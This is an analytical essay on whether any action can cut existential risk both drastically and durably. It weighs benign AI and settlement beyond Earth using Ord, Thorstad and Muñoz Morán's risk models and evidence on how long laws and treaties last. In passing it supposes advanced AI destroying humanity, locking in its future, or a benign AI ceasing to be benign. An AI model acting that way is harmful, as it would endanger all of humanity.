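# Can Any Action Reduce Existential Risk Both Drastically and Durably? Benign AI and Settlement Beyond Earth as Candidates

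## What is being asked, and what "drastic" and "durable" mean

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Writers on the subject worry mostly about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, and several consider the total risk high. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the same date. David Thorstad cites both figures in *High risk, low reward* (2023) and asks how much good it would do to reduce such risks. The answer depends partly on how much of the risk an action removes and how long the reduction lasts.

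Arvo Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* (2023), built a mathematical model of that question for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He hypothesised that "actions that drastically reduce risk and do so for a long time are rare". Some actions might cut risk a lot but only briefly, while others might cut it very little but for a long time. As part of this empirical hypothesis, he suggested that an action's effect is unlikely to last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and because somebody else would often have done the same thing later. The hypothesis matters because, according to Rethink Priorities' summary of his findings, *How bad would human extinction be?*, reducing risk has great value only if the reduction lasts relatively long. The summary adds that such long effects may be implausible.

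In the online discussion that followed, a forum user called Arepo disagreed and named two possible exceptions. One is benign AI, meaning highly capable AI that does not threaten humanity and helps keep other dangers low. The other is a humanity that has become sustainably multiplanetary, with self-sustaining settlements on several worlds. A settlement is self-sustaining if it could survive and rebuild indefinitely after supplies from Earth stopped. Arepo thought people had neglected this second idea, and argued that the more places people live in, the larger a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, and that larger disasters are less probable. The argument assumes that AI does not first destroy humanity or lock in its future, and that no technology can wreck every settlement at once.

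Arepo was also highly sceptical that AI could keep arbitrary values (whichever ones its makers happened to choose) fixed for millions to trillions of years.

Muñoz Morán conceded that benign AI and interstellar travel would probably have a big impact, and that their success might lower risk significantly and for a long time. But he thought any given intervention was unlikely to make major progress towards either, so he was still inclined to doubt that many interventions are both drastic and lasting. The two writers were partly discussing different things, since the original claim was about actions and the proposed exceptions are states of the world.

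### The terms

Extinction risk, the risk that humanity ends, is narrower than existential risk. A permanent worldwide tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even with billions of people still alive. Most of the formal models measure only extinction risk, and Muñoz Morán calls the older label "existential" a misnomer for what they compute. The distinction matters for both candidates because an AI or a string of settlements could keep people alive indefinitely in conditions that waste nearly all of humanity's potential.

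Per-century risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given century, if it has not happened before. At a constant 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of getting through one century, 64% for two and about 11% for ten. Even at 1% per century, the chance of the catastrophe happening within a hundred centuries is about 63%.

Thorstad, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), calls this accumulated figure cumulative risk and shows how far it can differ from the per-century figure. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting another billion years, a constant per-century risk would have to be below about two in a million. For a 50% chance, it would have to be less than seven in a hundred million. Keeping humanity safe on cosmic timescales requires per-century risk of that order, which is far lower than halving today's risk would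 achieve.

The size of a reduction, which Muñoz Morán writes as *f*, is the fraction of the existing risk that an action removes while it works. An action that cuts risk from 20% to 10% has *f* = 0.5, and so does one that cuts it from 2% to 1%, although the first removes ten percentage points and the second removes one. Persistence, or *P*, is how long an action keeps the risk lower than it would otherwise have been. Muñoz Morán imagines an action in year 1 that lowers risk for ten years, where somebody else would have taken the same action in year 5. He leaves open how to score it, but by this definition its persistence is four years, because from year 5 the other person's action would have lowered the risk anyway.

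Muñoz Morán set no threshold for "drastically" or for "a long time", but we can base thresholds on his numbers. He calls a 50% reduction extreme and uses it only to make his graphs legible; for realistic estimates he takes *f* = 0.0001. So a cut of around half or more of all existential risk can fairly count as drastic. An effect counts as durable if it lasts much longer than his 50 years, for at least centuries. These thresholds are low compared with what the two candidates might achieve, and a candidate could meet both without coming close to securing safety for a billion years.

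The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote of civilisations that acquire world-altering technology and either learn to restrain themselves or perish. In one of Muñoz Morán's examples, risk is about 20% over the coming century and then drops to 0.01% a year, or roughly 1% per century. In the version given in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's argument, risk is elevated for fewer than 50 centuries and then falls below 1% per century. The hypothesis does not include a cause for this fall. Benign AI and settlement beyond Earth are two proposed causes.

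Lock-in is an event after which some previously uncertain feature of civilisation is very likely to stay within a narrow range. The definition comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls it the best definition he knows. In his example, AI far more capable than people exists, and the United States and China compete to become the global hegemon, a power that no rival can overturn. The winner's system of government might change a great deal afterwards, but the long-run future could still depend on which country won. Lock-in therefore doesn't require everything to stay the same, and the feature it preserves may be terrible.

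Value lock-in is the special case in which the narrow range applies to the values of all powerful actors. Arepo doubts that AI could produce this on demand. That doubt does not necessarily rule out Arepo's own candidate, because a benign AI might keep risk low while values kept changing within some safe range. But if nothing can keep values within any range, a benign AI may eventually stop being benign, and its protection would then end.

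### Four actions, sorted by size and duration

Whether an action is drastic has to depend on the share of all existential risk it removes. Otherwise any complete solution to a minor danger would count as drastic. The four actions below differ in how drastic and how durable they are.

| Action | Share of all existential risk removed | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on AI computing power, soon repealed | Possibly large | 5 years |
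| Shield in space against asteroids | Very small | Thousands of years |
| Symbolic pledge | Close to nothing | Short |
| Permanent end to engineered pandemics | Depends on the other dangers | For ever |

The computing limit and the shield are Muñoz Morán's own illustrations of persistence. He supposes that the computing limit is a law that the next election cycle will undo. If AI accounted for most of the risk during the five years the law was in force, and the law worked, the reduction could be drastic while it lasted. The shield works for millennia, but only against asteroids. If asteroids make up one ten-thousandth of the total risk, even a flawless shield has *f* = 0.0001. The pledge might be a joint declaration by governments that they will take existential risk seriously, with no funding and no way to check that they do.

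Ending engineered pandemics for good is durable by stipulation. Whether it is also drastic, and so a counterexample to the rarity claim, depends on what Thorstad calls background risk, the existential risk from every other source. He splits the total per-century risk *r* into *b*, the risk from biological catastrophes, and *n*, the risk from everything else, so that *r* = *b* + *n*. Removing *b* entirely gives *f* = *b*/*r*. For *b*, Thorstad uses estimates that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published in 2017. Their three methods give results from 1.6 in a million to 2 in a hundred per century. If the total risk is 20%, the highest estimate makes *f* one tenth and the lowest makes it less than one in a hundred thousand.

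On those numbers, permanently ending engineered pandemics would be a great achievement, but it would leave at least nine tenths of existential risk in place. If biology instead contributed 2% and everything else 1%, it would remove two thirds of the total, a clear exception to Muñoz Morán's rule. That exception is hypothetical, because no one has a method for ending engineered pandemics permanently. *High risk, low reward* notes that Thorstad knows of no proposed intervention that could achieve the limiting case, the removal of all existential risk for all time.

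### Lasting reductions, lasting benefits, and events

"Durable" action against existential risk can mean two different things. The action may keep the risk down for a long time, or it may lower the risk only briefly but have lasting benefits, because humanity survived a danger that would otherwise have killed it.

An example from Muñoz Morán shows how a brief reduction in risk can have a long benefit. The risk over six successive periods is 50%, 50%, 20%, 40%, 10% and 20%. An action halves the risk in the first three periods, to 25%, 25% and 10%, and has no effect on the risk after that, so its persistence is three periods. But it still raises the probability of surviving all six periods from about 9% to about 22%, because that probability is the product of the survival chances in each period.

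This explains a common view, which Forethought's essay describes and partly disputes, that the effects of most attempts to influence the far future fade over time, while the effects of preventing extinction last. It doesn't refute the claim that large and lasting reductions in risk are rare, because Muñoz Morán's model already counts the benefits of survival, and his claim is about how long the risk itself stays reduced.

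The two are especially easy to confuse in the time of perils. Suppose that risk is 20% this century and, if humanity survives, 1% per century afterwards. An action that helps humanity through this century raises the chance of reaching the safer period but leaves the risk in that period at 1%. Suppose instead that risk would stay at 20% per century indefinitely, but some development lowers it to 1% and keeps it there. That is a lasting reduction, with *f* = 0.95. Arepo put forward benign AI and settlement as developments of this sort.

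An event of that kind is different from an action that makes it more likely. If the arrival of benign AI would remove 90% of existential risk for as long as civilisation lasts, its effect would be both drastic and durable. But a research grant that raises the probability of that arrival by one in a hundred thousand would remove, in expectation, about nine millionths of the risk. The grant could still be worth funding, but the reduction would not be drastic, and even a thousand such grants would not be an exception to Muñoz Morán's rule. The same reasoning applies to a rocket programme that brings a self-sustaining settlement on another planet slightly closer.

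The exchange raises three questions. Are actions with large and lasting effects on existential risk as rare as Muñoz Morán supposes? Would a benign AI, or a civilisation that keeps spreading to other planets, reduce risk that much for that long? If one of them would, can anyone do something now to make it appreciably more likely? Arepo's comment is mostly about whether the candidates would work, and Muñoz Morán's reply is mostly about whether an intervention can bring them about, so both could be right.

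## How the size and duration of a risk reduction determine its value

Toby Ord devised a simple model for valuing reductions in extinction risk, and Adamczewski and Thorstad developed it further. *High risk, low reward* gives its simplest form, in which each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. There is no further value after extinction.

Humanity's chance of getting through one century is 1 − *r*, its chance of getting through two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

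*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + …

Each term equals the previous one multiplied by 1 − *r*, so the series adds up to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries like this one, and if the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

### A reduction that lasts one century

Suppose an action removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and has no effect on later risk. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. By surviving, humanity gains the century itself, worth *v*, and also the future that follows. Because risk is constant, that future looks exactly as the future does today and is worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The two together come to *v*/*r*. Multiplying the added chance of survival by what humanity gains from surviving gives

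*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The same proportional cut removes more risk in a more dangerous world, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century. Thorstad points out that removing a trillionth of the risk is then worth a trillionth of a century, and that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

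High risk appears to weaken the case for acting even more when the reduction is measured in percentage points. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005*v*, while cutting a 0.2% risk by the same amount is worth 0.5*v*, a hundred times as much.

### A reduction that lasts longer

If an action eliminated all risk for *N* centuries, its value would be *Nv*, because humanity would be sure of those centuries and would then face the same future as before. For a partial but permanent cut, we can put the reduced risk, (1 − *f*)*r*, into the formula for the value of the future and subtract the original value. The result is

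*vf*/((1 − *f*)*r*).

With *r* at 20%, cutting the risk in every century by 10% is worth only five ninths of *v*, while halving it is worth 5*v* and cutting it by 90% is worth 45*v*.

The value of a cut that lasts *N* centuries lies between these cases. It equals the value of the permanent cut multiplied by the probability that humanity, living at the reduced risk, would go extinct within those *N* centuries. If humanity is still alive when the effect ends, the temporary cut lacks the value a permanent one would have added from then on. The values below assume a starting risk of 20%.

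| How long the cut lasts | Risk halved | Risk cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.5*v* | 0.9*v* |
| 10 centuries | 3.3*v* | 8.2*v* |
| 100 centuries | 5.0*v* | 39*v* |
| For ever | 5*v* | 45*v* |

Size and duration reinforce each other, because a long-lasting effect is valuable only if the remaining risk is low enough for people to survive to benefit from it. A 90% cut in risk is worth less than twice as much as a halving if the effect lasts one century, but nine times as much if it lasts forever. Extending a halving from a hundred centuries to eternity adds almost no value, because at the remaining risk of 10% per century, humanity has only about a one in 200 chance of lasting even fifty centuries.

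Thorstad regards 45*v* as a modest return on such an optimistic assumption. It is modest compared with the claim he is attacking, that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but it would still equal the value of 4,500 years of civilisation.

### How low the risk has to fall

In the same model, humanity survives *N* centuries with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*, where *r* is the risk per century. For large *N*, a "drastic" reduction has to bring *r* down to roughly 0.69/*N* to give humanity an even chance of surviving that long.

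| Length of time | Per-century risk that gives an even chance of survival | How many times lower than 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 7 in 1,000 | 29 |
| 1 million years | 7 in 100,000 | 2,900 |
| 1 billion years | 7 in 100 million | 2.9 million |
| 1 trillion years | 7 in 100 billion | 2.9 billion |

A 90% reduction is drastic by ordinary standards, but cutting existential risk from 20% to 2% per century still leaves humanity with less than an even chance of surviving 10,000 years. An even chance of surviving a million years requires a reduction of about 99.97% that lasts the entire period.

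Thorstad uses this arithmetic against a well-known estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom assumed, in a scenario he calls conservative, that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which would allow about 10¹⁶ future lives. He multiplied 10¹⁶ by 10⁻⁸ and concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. But the risk in that calculation is cumulative over a billion years, and even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long requires the per-century risk of about two in a million mentioned earlier, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. In Thorstad's view, a tiny cut in cumulative risk therefore requires an enormous cut in per-century risk, much of it in distant centuries that nobody alive today can control.

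In an online reply to Thorstad, Ord agreed that surviving for a billion years requires very low risk, but denied that the action Bostrom was evaluating has to bring risk that low. He argued that Bostrom's estimate requires only some chance, perhaps one in a million, that risk will fall that far for any reason. As evidence that such low risk is possible, he cited the nautilus, a shelled sea creature whose family has survived for about 500 million years.

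Ord is right that if this century is dangerous and all later ones are almost perfectly safe, an action that reduces this century's risk by a hundred-millionth reduces the cumulative risk by nearly as much, even though it did not cause the later safety. The nautilus is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a form of life can face very little natural risk for a very long time, and the dangers that worry Ord come mainly from technology.

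### Short danger followed by safety

Ord's reply depends on some version of the time of perils, and *High risk, low reward* extends the model to include it. Suppose risk is *r* per century for *N* centuries and much lower afterwards, and let *S* be the value of the future once the safe period begins. Without any action, humanity reaches the safe period with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*. Cutting only this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises that probability by *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1). Most of the action's value is this increase multiplied by *S*. The rest comes from extra centuries during the dangerous period and is always less than *v*.

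Thorstad applies this to a 10% cut in a risk of 20%. If the danger lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 1%, the action is worth 1.6*v*. If risk falls to 0.01%, it is worth 160*v*. But if the danger lasts fifty centuries, the action is worth about 0.1*v* in either case, the same as if the risk never fell. He compares the two situations to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and one who has the same chance on each day of a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on surviving the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die whatever happens today.

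So the time of perils greatly increases the value of a brief reduction in risk only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low.

### Muñoz Morán's version

Muñoz Morán measured time in years instead of centuries, so that an effect could last less than a century, and let both risk and value change over time. The expected value of the future is then the sum of each year's value multiplied by the probability of surviving to that year. He combined four risk paths with five value paths, making 20 scenarios. Risk may stay constant, fall after one dangerous period, fall and then rise again in a second dangerous period, or decline gradually. The value of a year may stay constant, grow in proportion to time or to its square or cube, or rise quickly and then level off. Cubic growth is meant to represent a civilisation spreading through space, since the volume of an expanding sphere grows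 that way.

His time-of-perils example assumes that risk is 0.2229% per year for a century and 0.01% per year after that. It also assumes that the universe ends after 10,000 years and that each year of survival is worth as much as one year of today's world. The future is then worth about 5,116.5 years. An action that halves risk for the next five years raises the chance of surviving them from about 98.9% to 99.4%. This raises the future's value to about 5,145.2 years, so the action is worth about 28.6 years. If risk instead stayed at 0.2229% per year indefinitely, the same action would be worth about two and a half years. In the time-of-perils case, most of the action's value therefore comes from the safer period after the first century, long after the action has stopped reducing risk.

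Muñoz Morán's main results use his more realistic reduction of 0.01%. A selection of them follows, in years of today's world.

| Scenario | Effect lasts 1 year | 50 years | 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, constant value | 0.0001 | 0.0047 | 0.044 |
| Time of perils, constant value | 0.0018 | 0.088 | 0.31 |
| Constant risk, cubic growth in value | 0.067 | 3.4 | 98 |
| Time of perils, cubic growth in value | 10,900 | 546,000 | 2.02 million |

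The smallest entry, 0.0001 years or about 53 minutes, is the *fv* of the simple model with a year in place of a century. With constant risk and value, lengthening the effect from one year to 2,000 makes it about 440 times as valuable. (The report's prose says that persistence can raise the value by up to 30 times and gives a maximum of two billion years under cubic growth and a time of perils. The table supports neither figure.)

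The longer a risk reduction lasts, the less each extra year adds to its value. Between 50 and 2,000 years, each extra year adds on average only about a fifth as much value as a year in the first 50. A reduction that lasts 2,000 years has roughly 99% of the value of a permanent one, since at a risk of 20% per century humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving that long. Muñoz Morán concludes that extra persistence is worth most to actions whose effects are short-lived. This holds under his assumptions, but it doesn't apply to an event that brought risk close to zero, because humanity would then be much more likely to survive into the later years.

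In the time of perils, extending a risk reduction from 50 years to 2,000 multiplies its value by only about 3.5, compared with about nine under constant risk. Most of the danger falls in the first century, and a small percentage cut in a risk that is already low achieves little. With constant value, adding a second dangerous period makes a one-year reduction worth nearly a fifth less, because the future is shorter, but makes a 2,000-year reduction worth about a fifth more, because it covers both periods.

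The assumption about growth matters far more than any of this. In the time of perils, the same action is worth about six million times as much if value grows cubically as it is if value stays constant. Growth also makes the action's value depend on the level of risk again. *High risk, low reward* finds that when the value of a century grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5*v* if the constant risk is 20%, and about five million *v* if it is 0.02%. The cut is worth more when risk is low because most of a growing civilisation's value comes late, and only a safe civilisation is likely to survive that long.

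### Is constant risk a reasonable assumption?

The formulas for constant risk are easy to use, but they have a strange consequence over long periods. A reader of the forum version published by Rethink Priorities noticed that risk after the time of perils never fell below one in 10,000 per year. Even at that rate, the chance of surviving another million years is about 10⁻⁴³, and the chance of surviving another ten million is about 10⁻⁴³⁴. These odds would be no better for a civilisation that had already survived two million years. The reader thought that this practically amounted to assuming that long-lived, technologically advanced civilisations are impossible.

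Numbers that economists use have similar consequences. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, put the probability of extinction at 0.1% per year when discounting future benefits. Although this makes little difference to a decision about the next few decades, *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that if the rate stayed constant, humanity would have a 99.3% chance of going extinct within 5,000 years and less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000.

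Muñoz Morán accepted much of the criticism. He said that a much lower floor might be more realistic, that constant risk over very long eras was unlikely, and that readers should not anchor on his default parameters. He also pointed out that risk might rise in future. His floor is equivalent to a 99% chance of surviving each century, which looks optimistic from the start of that century.

#### Uncertainty between a doomed future and a safe one

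*Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* argues that halving a constant risk of 50% per century doubles humanity's expected lifetime from two centuries to four, and that a second halving doubles it again. A reply observed that a constant risk of 50% per century leaves about a 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ chance of lasting a million years, a typical lifespan for a mammal species. The reply called this figure absurd and attributed it to modelling "as though you have infinite certainty in a constant hazard rate".

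Carl Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, made the case in more general terms. The essay he was answering proposed discounting future lives by the rate of catastrophe. Shulman thought it more likely than not that civilisation, if it survives the next few centuries, will reach a stable state with almost no existential risk. He roughly guessed that the risk in that state would be one in a million per century. The future is short in expectation only if one is more than 99% confident that no such state is attainable. He drew on the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when a discount rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods.

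Suppose there is an even chance that risk is 20% in every century and an even chance that it is one in a million in every century. Humanity would last about four centuries on average in the first case and about a million in the second, so its expected lifespan is about 500,000 centuries, or 50 million years. Averaging the two rates instead gives a risk of about 10% per century and an expected lifespan of only nine centuries. This is wrong because humanity is unlikely to survive for long at the higher rate, so the longer it survives, the more likely it is to be in the safe case. If humanity is still alive after ten centuries, that probability has risen from 50% to about 90%, and after fifty it is above 99.99%.

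At Shulman's guess of one in a million per century, humanity would have about a 99% chance of lasting a million years. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* considers the equivalent figure of 0.001% per thousand years and finds that the chance of lasting a billion years is only about 0.0045%. Even a level of risk that is very low by present standards would therefore be too high for the longest cosmic timescales.

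#### Learning from survival

Another comment in the Rethink Priorities discussion assumes that the risk of extinction per century is constant but unknown, with every value between 0 and 100% equally likely. The probability of extinction in the first century is then one half. Surviving that century is evidence that the risk is low, so the probability of extinction in the second falls to one third. In general, if humanity survives to the *n*th century, the probability of extinction during that century is 1/(*n* + 1). This follows from Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method for estimating the probability of an event from how often it has happened before.

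The chance of surviving at least *n* centuries is also 1/(*n* + 1). For a million years this is about one in 10,000, whereas a known constant risk of 20% per century gives about 10⁻⁹⁶⁹. The starting assumption is crude, as the comment acknowledges, and few people would put the risk this century at 50%. If every century has the same value, the expected value of the future is also fairly modest, because the expected number of centuries that humanity survives within the next billion years is only about 16. That number grows without limit over longer periods, but very slowly.

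#### Uncertainty in a growing civilisation

Christian Tarsney's model, which Thorstad discusses in *Three mistakes*, combines uncertainty with growth. Tarsney assumes that humanity begins settling the stars after a thousand years and spreads in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. He compares a project that makes extinction in the next thousand years slightly less likely with a health programme of the same cost. The project does more expected good if the annual risk of extinction is below 0.0135%, or about 1.3% per century. Thorstad replies that settlers would stay on each planet for a long time before moving on. If they take a thousand years to fill each one, the threshold falls to about 0.15% per century.

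Tarsney also allows the rate to be uncertain, which matters greatly when value grows with the cube of time. In Muñoz Morán's formula for that case, the value of the future is close to 6*v*/*r*⁴ when the risk is low, so a rate ten times lower makes the future ten thousand times as valuable. If someone is 99% confident in one rate and gives a 1% probability to a rate ten times lower, the lower rate contributes about a hundred times as much expected value. A threshold such as 1.3% therefore doesn't settle the question for anyone who takes lower rates seriously.

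#### What uncertainty does for brief and lasting reductions

These replies refute the claim that humanity almost certainly has a short future, but not all of them raise the value of reducing risk now. In the simple model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv* at every constant level of risk, so it is worth *fv* even if we do not know which level is correct. In the example where the risk is equally likely to be 20% or one in a million, halving it for a single century is still worth half a century.

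Halving the risk permanently is worth about 500,000 centuries in the same example, since the benefit in the safe case is enormous. This assumes that an action could halve a risk of one in a million as easily as a risk of 20%, but a commenter on *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* suggested that already small risks may be very hard to halve.

Uncertainty about future risk makes a brief reduction more valuable if the current danger might give way to safety. Suppose risk is 20% this century and will then either stay there or fall to one in a million per century. If the probability of the fall is 50%, halving this century's risk is worth about 50,000 centuries. If the probability is 1%, it is worth about 1,000. At one in 100,000 it is worth only 1.5, and at 10⁻¹⁵ it is worth 0.5, the same as if risk were constant at 20%.

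The remaining disagreement is mostly about how probable the time of perils hypothesis is. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, even if the hypothesis is unproven. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replies that the 1% itself needs an argument. The version of the hypothesis that supports astronomical values combines three strong claims: risk is 10–20% this century, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and it will then stay low without exception for a million years or longer. He doesn't find it obvious that the probability of all three being true is near 1%, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵. He adds that people can invent endless dramatic stories about the far future, and that most of these must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another.

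Yetter-Chappell answered that he had been explaining how expected value works and had used 1% only as an illustration. He added that Thorstad had called the case for the time of perils inconclusive in an earlier paper, which is a much weaker claim than that its probability is negligible. He is right about this, because an inconclusive case can easily leave a probability of several per cent. But Thorstad is also right that the probability has to come from evidence about what could make risk fall so far and stay there, not from the calculation itself.

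## The case that large and lasting reductions are rare

Muñoz Morán doubts that an action can lower existential risk for more than 50 years, first because political and technological changes can stop a measure from working. A government may repeal the measure or stop enforcing it, or a new invention may make it ineffective. For example, a limit on the computing power that companies may use to train AI achieves little once they can train dangerous systems without exceeding it.

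His second reason, that somebody else would probably have done the same later, matters even when a measure works perfectly. In his example of a ten-year measure that another person would have taken in year 5, the early action makes a difference for only four years. It may achieve even less if the other person's measure would also have lasted ten years, covering years 5 to 14. If the early action leads that person to do nothing, years 11 to 14 have no protection. Humanity gets ten years of protection either way, and if the underlying risk is the same every year, it is just as likely to survive all 14. Acting early then helps much only if the first few years are unusually dangerous, or if someone renews the measure when it runs out.

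To combine the two reasons, suppose a measure has a 1% chance of failing each year, and there is also a 1% chance each year that somebody else would have introduced it. The difference it makes then lasts about 50 years on average. For the average to reach 1,000 years, the two chances would have to add up to only 0.1% per year.

Risk could still fall and stay low for centuries if many people are ready to take the same protective measures, even though no single person's action would make a difference for long.

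Muñoz Morán offered the 50-year figure as a hypothesis, without data, and wrote that persistence probably deserved its own report. The asteroid shield he imagined would work for thousands of years, so he evidently accepted that some effects could last longer than 50 years.

Michael Dickens made a similar argument in 2020, in *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* He thought that nuclear disarmament treaties probably reduce existential risk, but that we should expect them to break down over time. The effects of most other efforts also seemed to him likely to diminish over the next few decades. He was "maybe 60%" confident that most efforts work only temporarily, and said this belief was more intuitive than empirical. He allowed for an exception, a friendly AI that could be expected to minimise existential risk from every cause.

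A confidence of 60% is not much support for a general rule. Dickens's claim that most efforts do not have lasting effects is also weaker than it may appear, because it would be true even if nearly half of them did.

### How long laws, constitutions and treaties last

The most useful evidence comes from American referendums. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 state policies that voters had approved or rejected since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Policies that barely pass should be like those that barely fail in most other ways, so the vote probably caused any later difference between them.

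A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. The vote's effect had therefore shrunk from 100 percentage points to about 40. Roughly 20 points of the decline came from states dropping policies that had passed, and nearly 40 came from states later adopting policies that had failed. In this sample, the chance that someone would do the same thing later mattered almost twice as much as the chance of reversal.

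Freitas-Groff estimates that a policy's effect has a half-life of about 50 years, which happens to match Muñoz Morán's limit. But most of the decline came in the first few decades, and it was slow after that. He estimates that passing a policy adds at least 100 years, on average, to the time it is in force, whereas charities had typically assumed about five. Smaller samples of legislation and of referendums in other countries showed a similar pattern. He attributes this persistence to people no longer thinking about the issue once the vote is over, so that nobody reopens it.

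He also checked whether important policies were less persistent than minor ones. Neither his five-point rating of each policy's impact nor official predictions of its effect on public finances predicted how long the vote's effect lasted. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the idea that large effects tend to be brief, and it doesn't support it.

Other results are less encouraging for efforts to reduce existential risk by law. Policies persisted less when they affected more people directly or received more news coverage beforehand. A law strict enough to remove half of all existential risk would probably be in the news constantly and have powerful opponents. Bills that fail in Congress also often pass later in a weaker form, so the lasting effect of passing a strong bill on the first attempt may be only the difference between that law and a weaker one.

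Supporters of a defeated proposal can try again without a new idea. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) examined local referendums on land preservation and found no systematic pattern of municipalities revising their strategies after losing their first vote. When they did revise them, voters appeared to respond well.

Constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws, but countries still replace them often. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton examined national constitutions written since 1789 and estimated that half last no more than about 19 years. But a new constitution may keep much of the old one, so the lifespan of the document can understate how long its main features survive.

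#### New START

Dickens used treaties as his example, and the recent history of nuclear arms control mostly supports him. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and the two governments extended it in 2021 for another five, as Hansler and Atwood (2026) explain in *Fears of nuclear arms race rise as US-Russia treaty expires*. Its terms did not allow a second extension.

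New START had begun to fail before it ended. Russia stopped allowing inspections and exchanging data in 2023, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), although both governments said they were still observing the limits. Russia then offered to keep observing them informally after the treaty expired. The United States had not responded to the offer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026).

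On 19 November 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. It repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. The formula has outlasted New START, perhaps because it imposes no obligations. Vladimir Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

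New START lasted 15 years, but its effects may last longer. According to Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, the number of warheads that the United States and Russia each had pointed at the other fell from around 12,000 at the height of the Cold War to 1,550 deployed under the treaty (NPR, *For the first time in decades*, 2026). The same article reported that arms-control experts did not expect an immediate arms race. Returning to Cold War numbers would take years, even if both governments wanted to.

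New START was also the last in a series of agreements. Isachenkov and Morris (2026), in *The last U.S.-Russian nuclear pact is about to expire*, point out that its end removed all caps on the two largest nuclear arsenals for the first time in more than half a century. One could count those decades as one durable achievement or several short ones, but the limits lasted only as long as successive governments kept negotiating.

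Other treaties have had very different lifespans. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty each lasted about 30 years before the United States withdrew, while the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970.

### From the lifespan of a policy to the size of a risk

These records measure whether a rule is still in force, not whether it still lowers existential risk. A ban on certain laboratory techniques could remain law for centuries after scientists had found other ways to make the same virus. Freitas-Groff suggests that policies last long enough that technology, more than politics, determines when they stop being useful. That seems especially likely for existential risk, since the main dangers come from fast-changing technologies.

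The records are also short. The referendum data cover about a century in one country whose political system survived throughout, and we can't infer from them what would still be in force after a thousand years. If the effect kept shrinking at the first century's average rate, about 16 of the original 100 percentage points would remain after two centuries. Freitas-Groff expects considerably more to remain because the decline had already slowed, but this is an extrapolation.

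No one has compiled a set of actions with measurements of how much existential risk each one removed and for how long, so no one can count how many were both drastic and durable. People have also had little time to produce examples. Deliberate efforts to prevent human extinction began in earnest only with nuclear weapons, and no action taken since late 1976 could yet have lasted 50 years.

Some sceptics think this lack of evidence should count against claims of lasting effects. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that when we can measure an intervention's effects accurately, as in global health, they decay to zero over years or decades. On this view, anyone who claims a permanent effect must provide evidence for it instead of building permanence into the definition of existential risk. The demand for evidence is reasonable, but the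 referendum results are a counterexample to the pattern of decay, because the measured effect was still large after a hundred years.

### Lasting reductions that are small

Durable actions are easier to find if they don't have to be drastic. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and the disease has not returned. Smallpox had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone, so eradicating it has had an enormous benefit. But the disease had circulated for many centuries without coming close to ending humanity, so its eradication lowered extinction risk very slightly at most.

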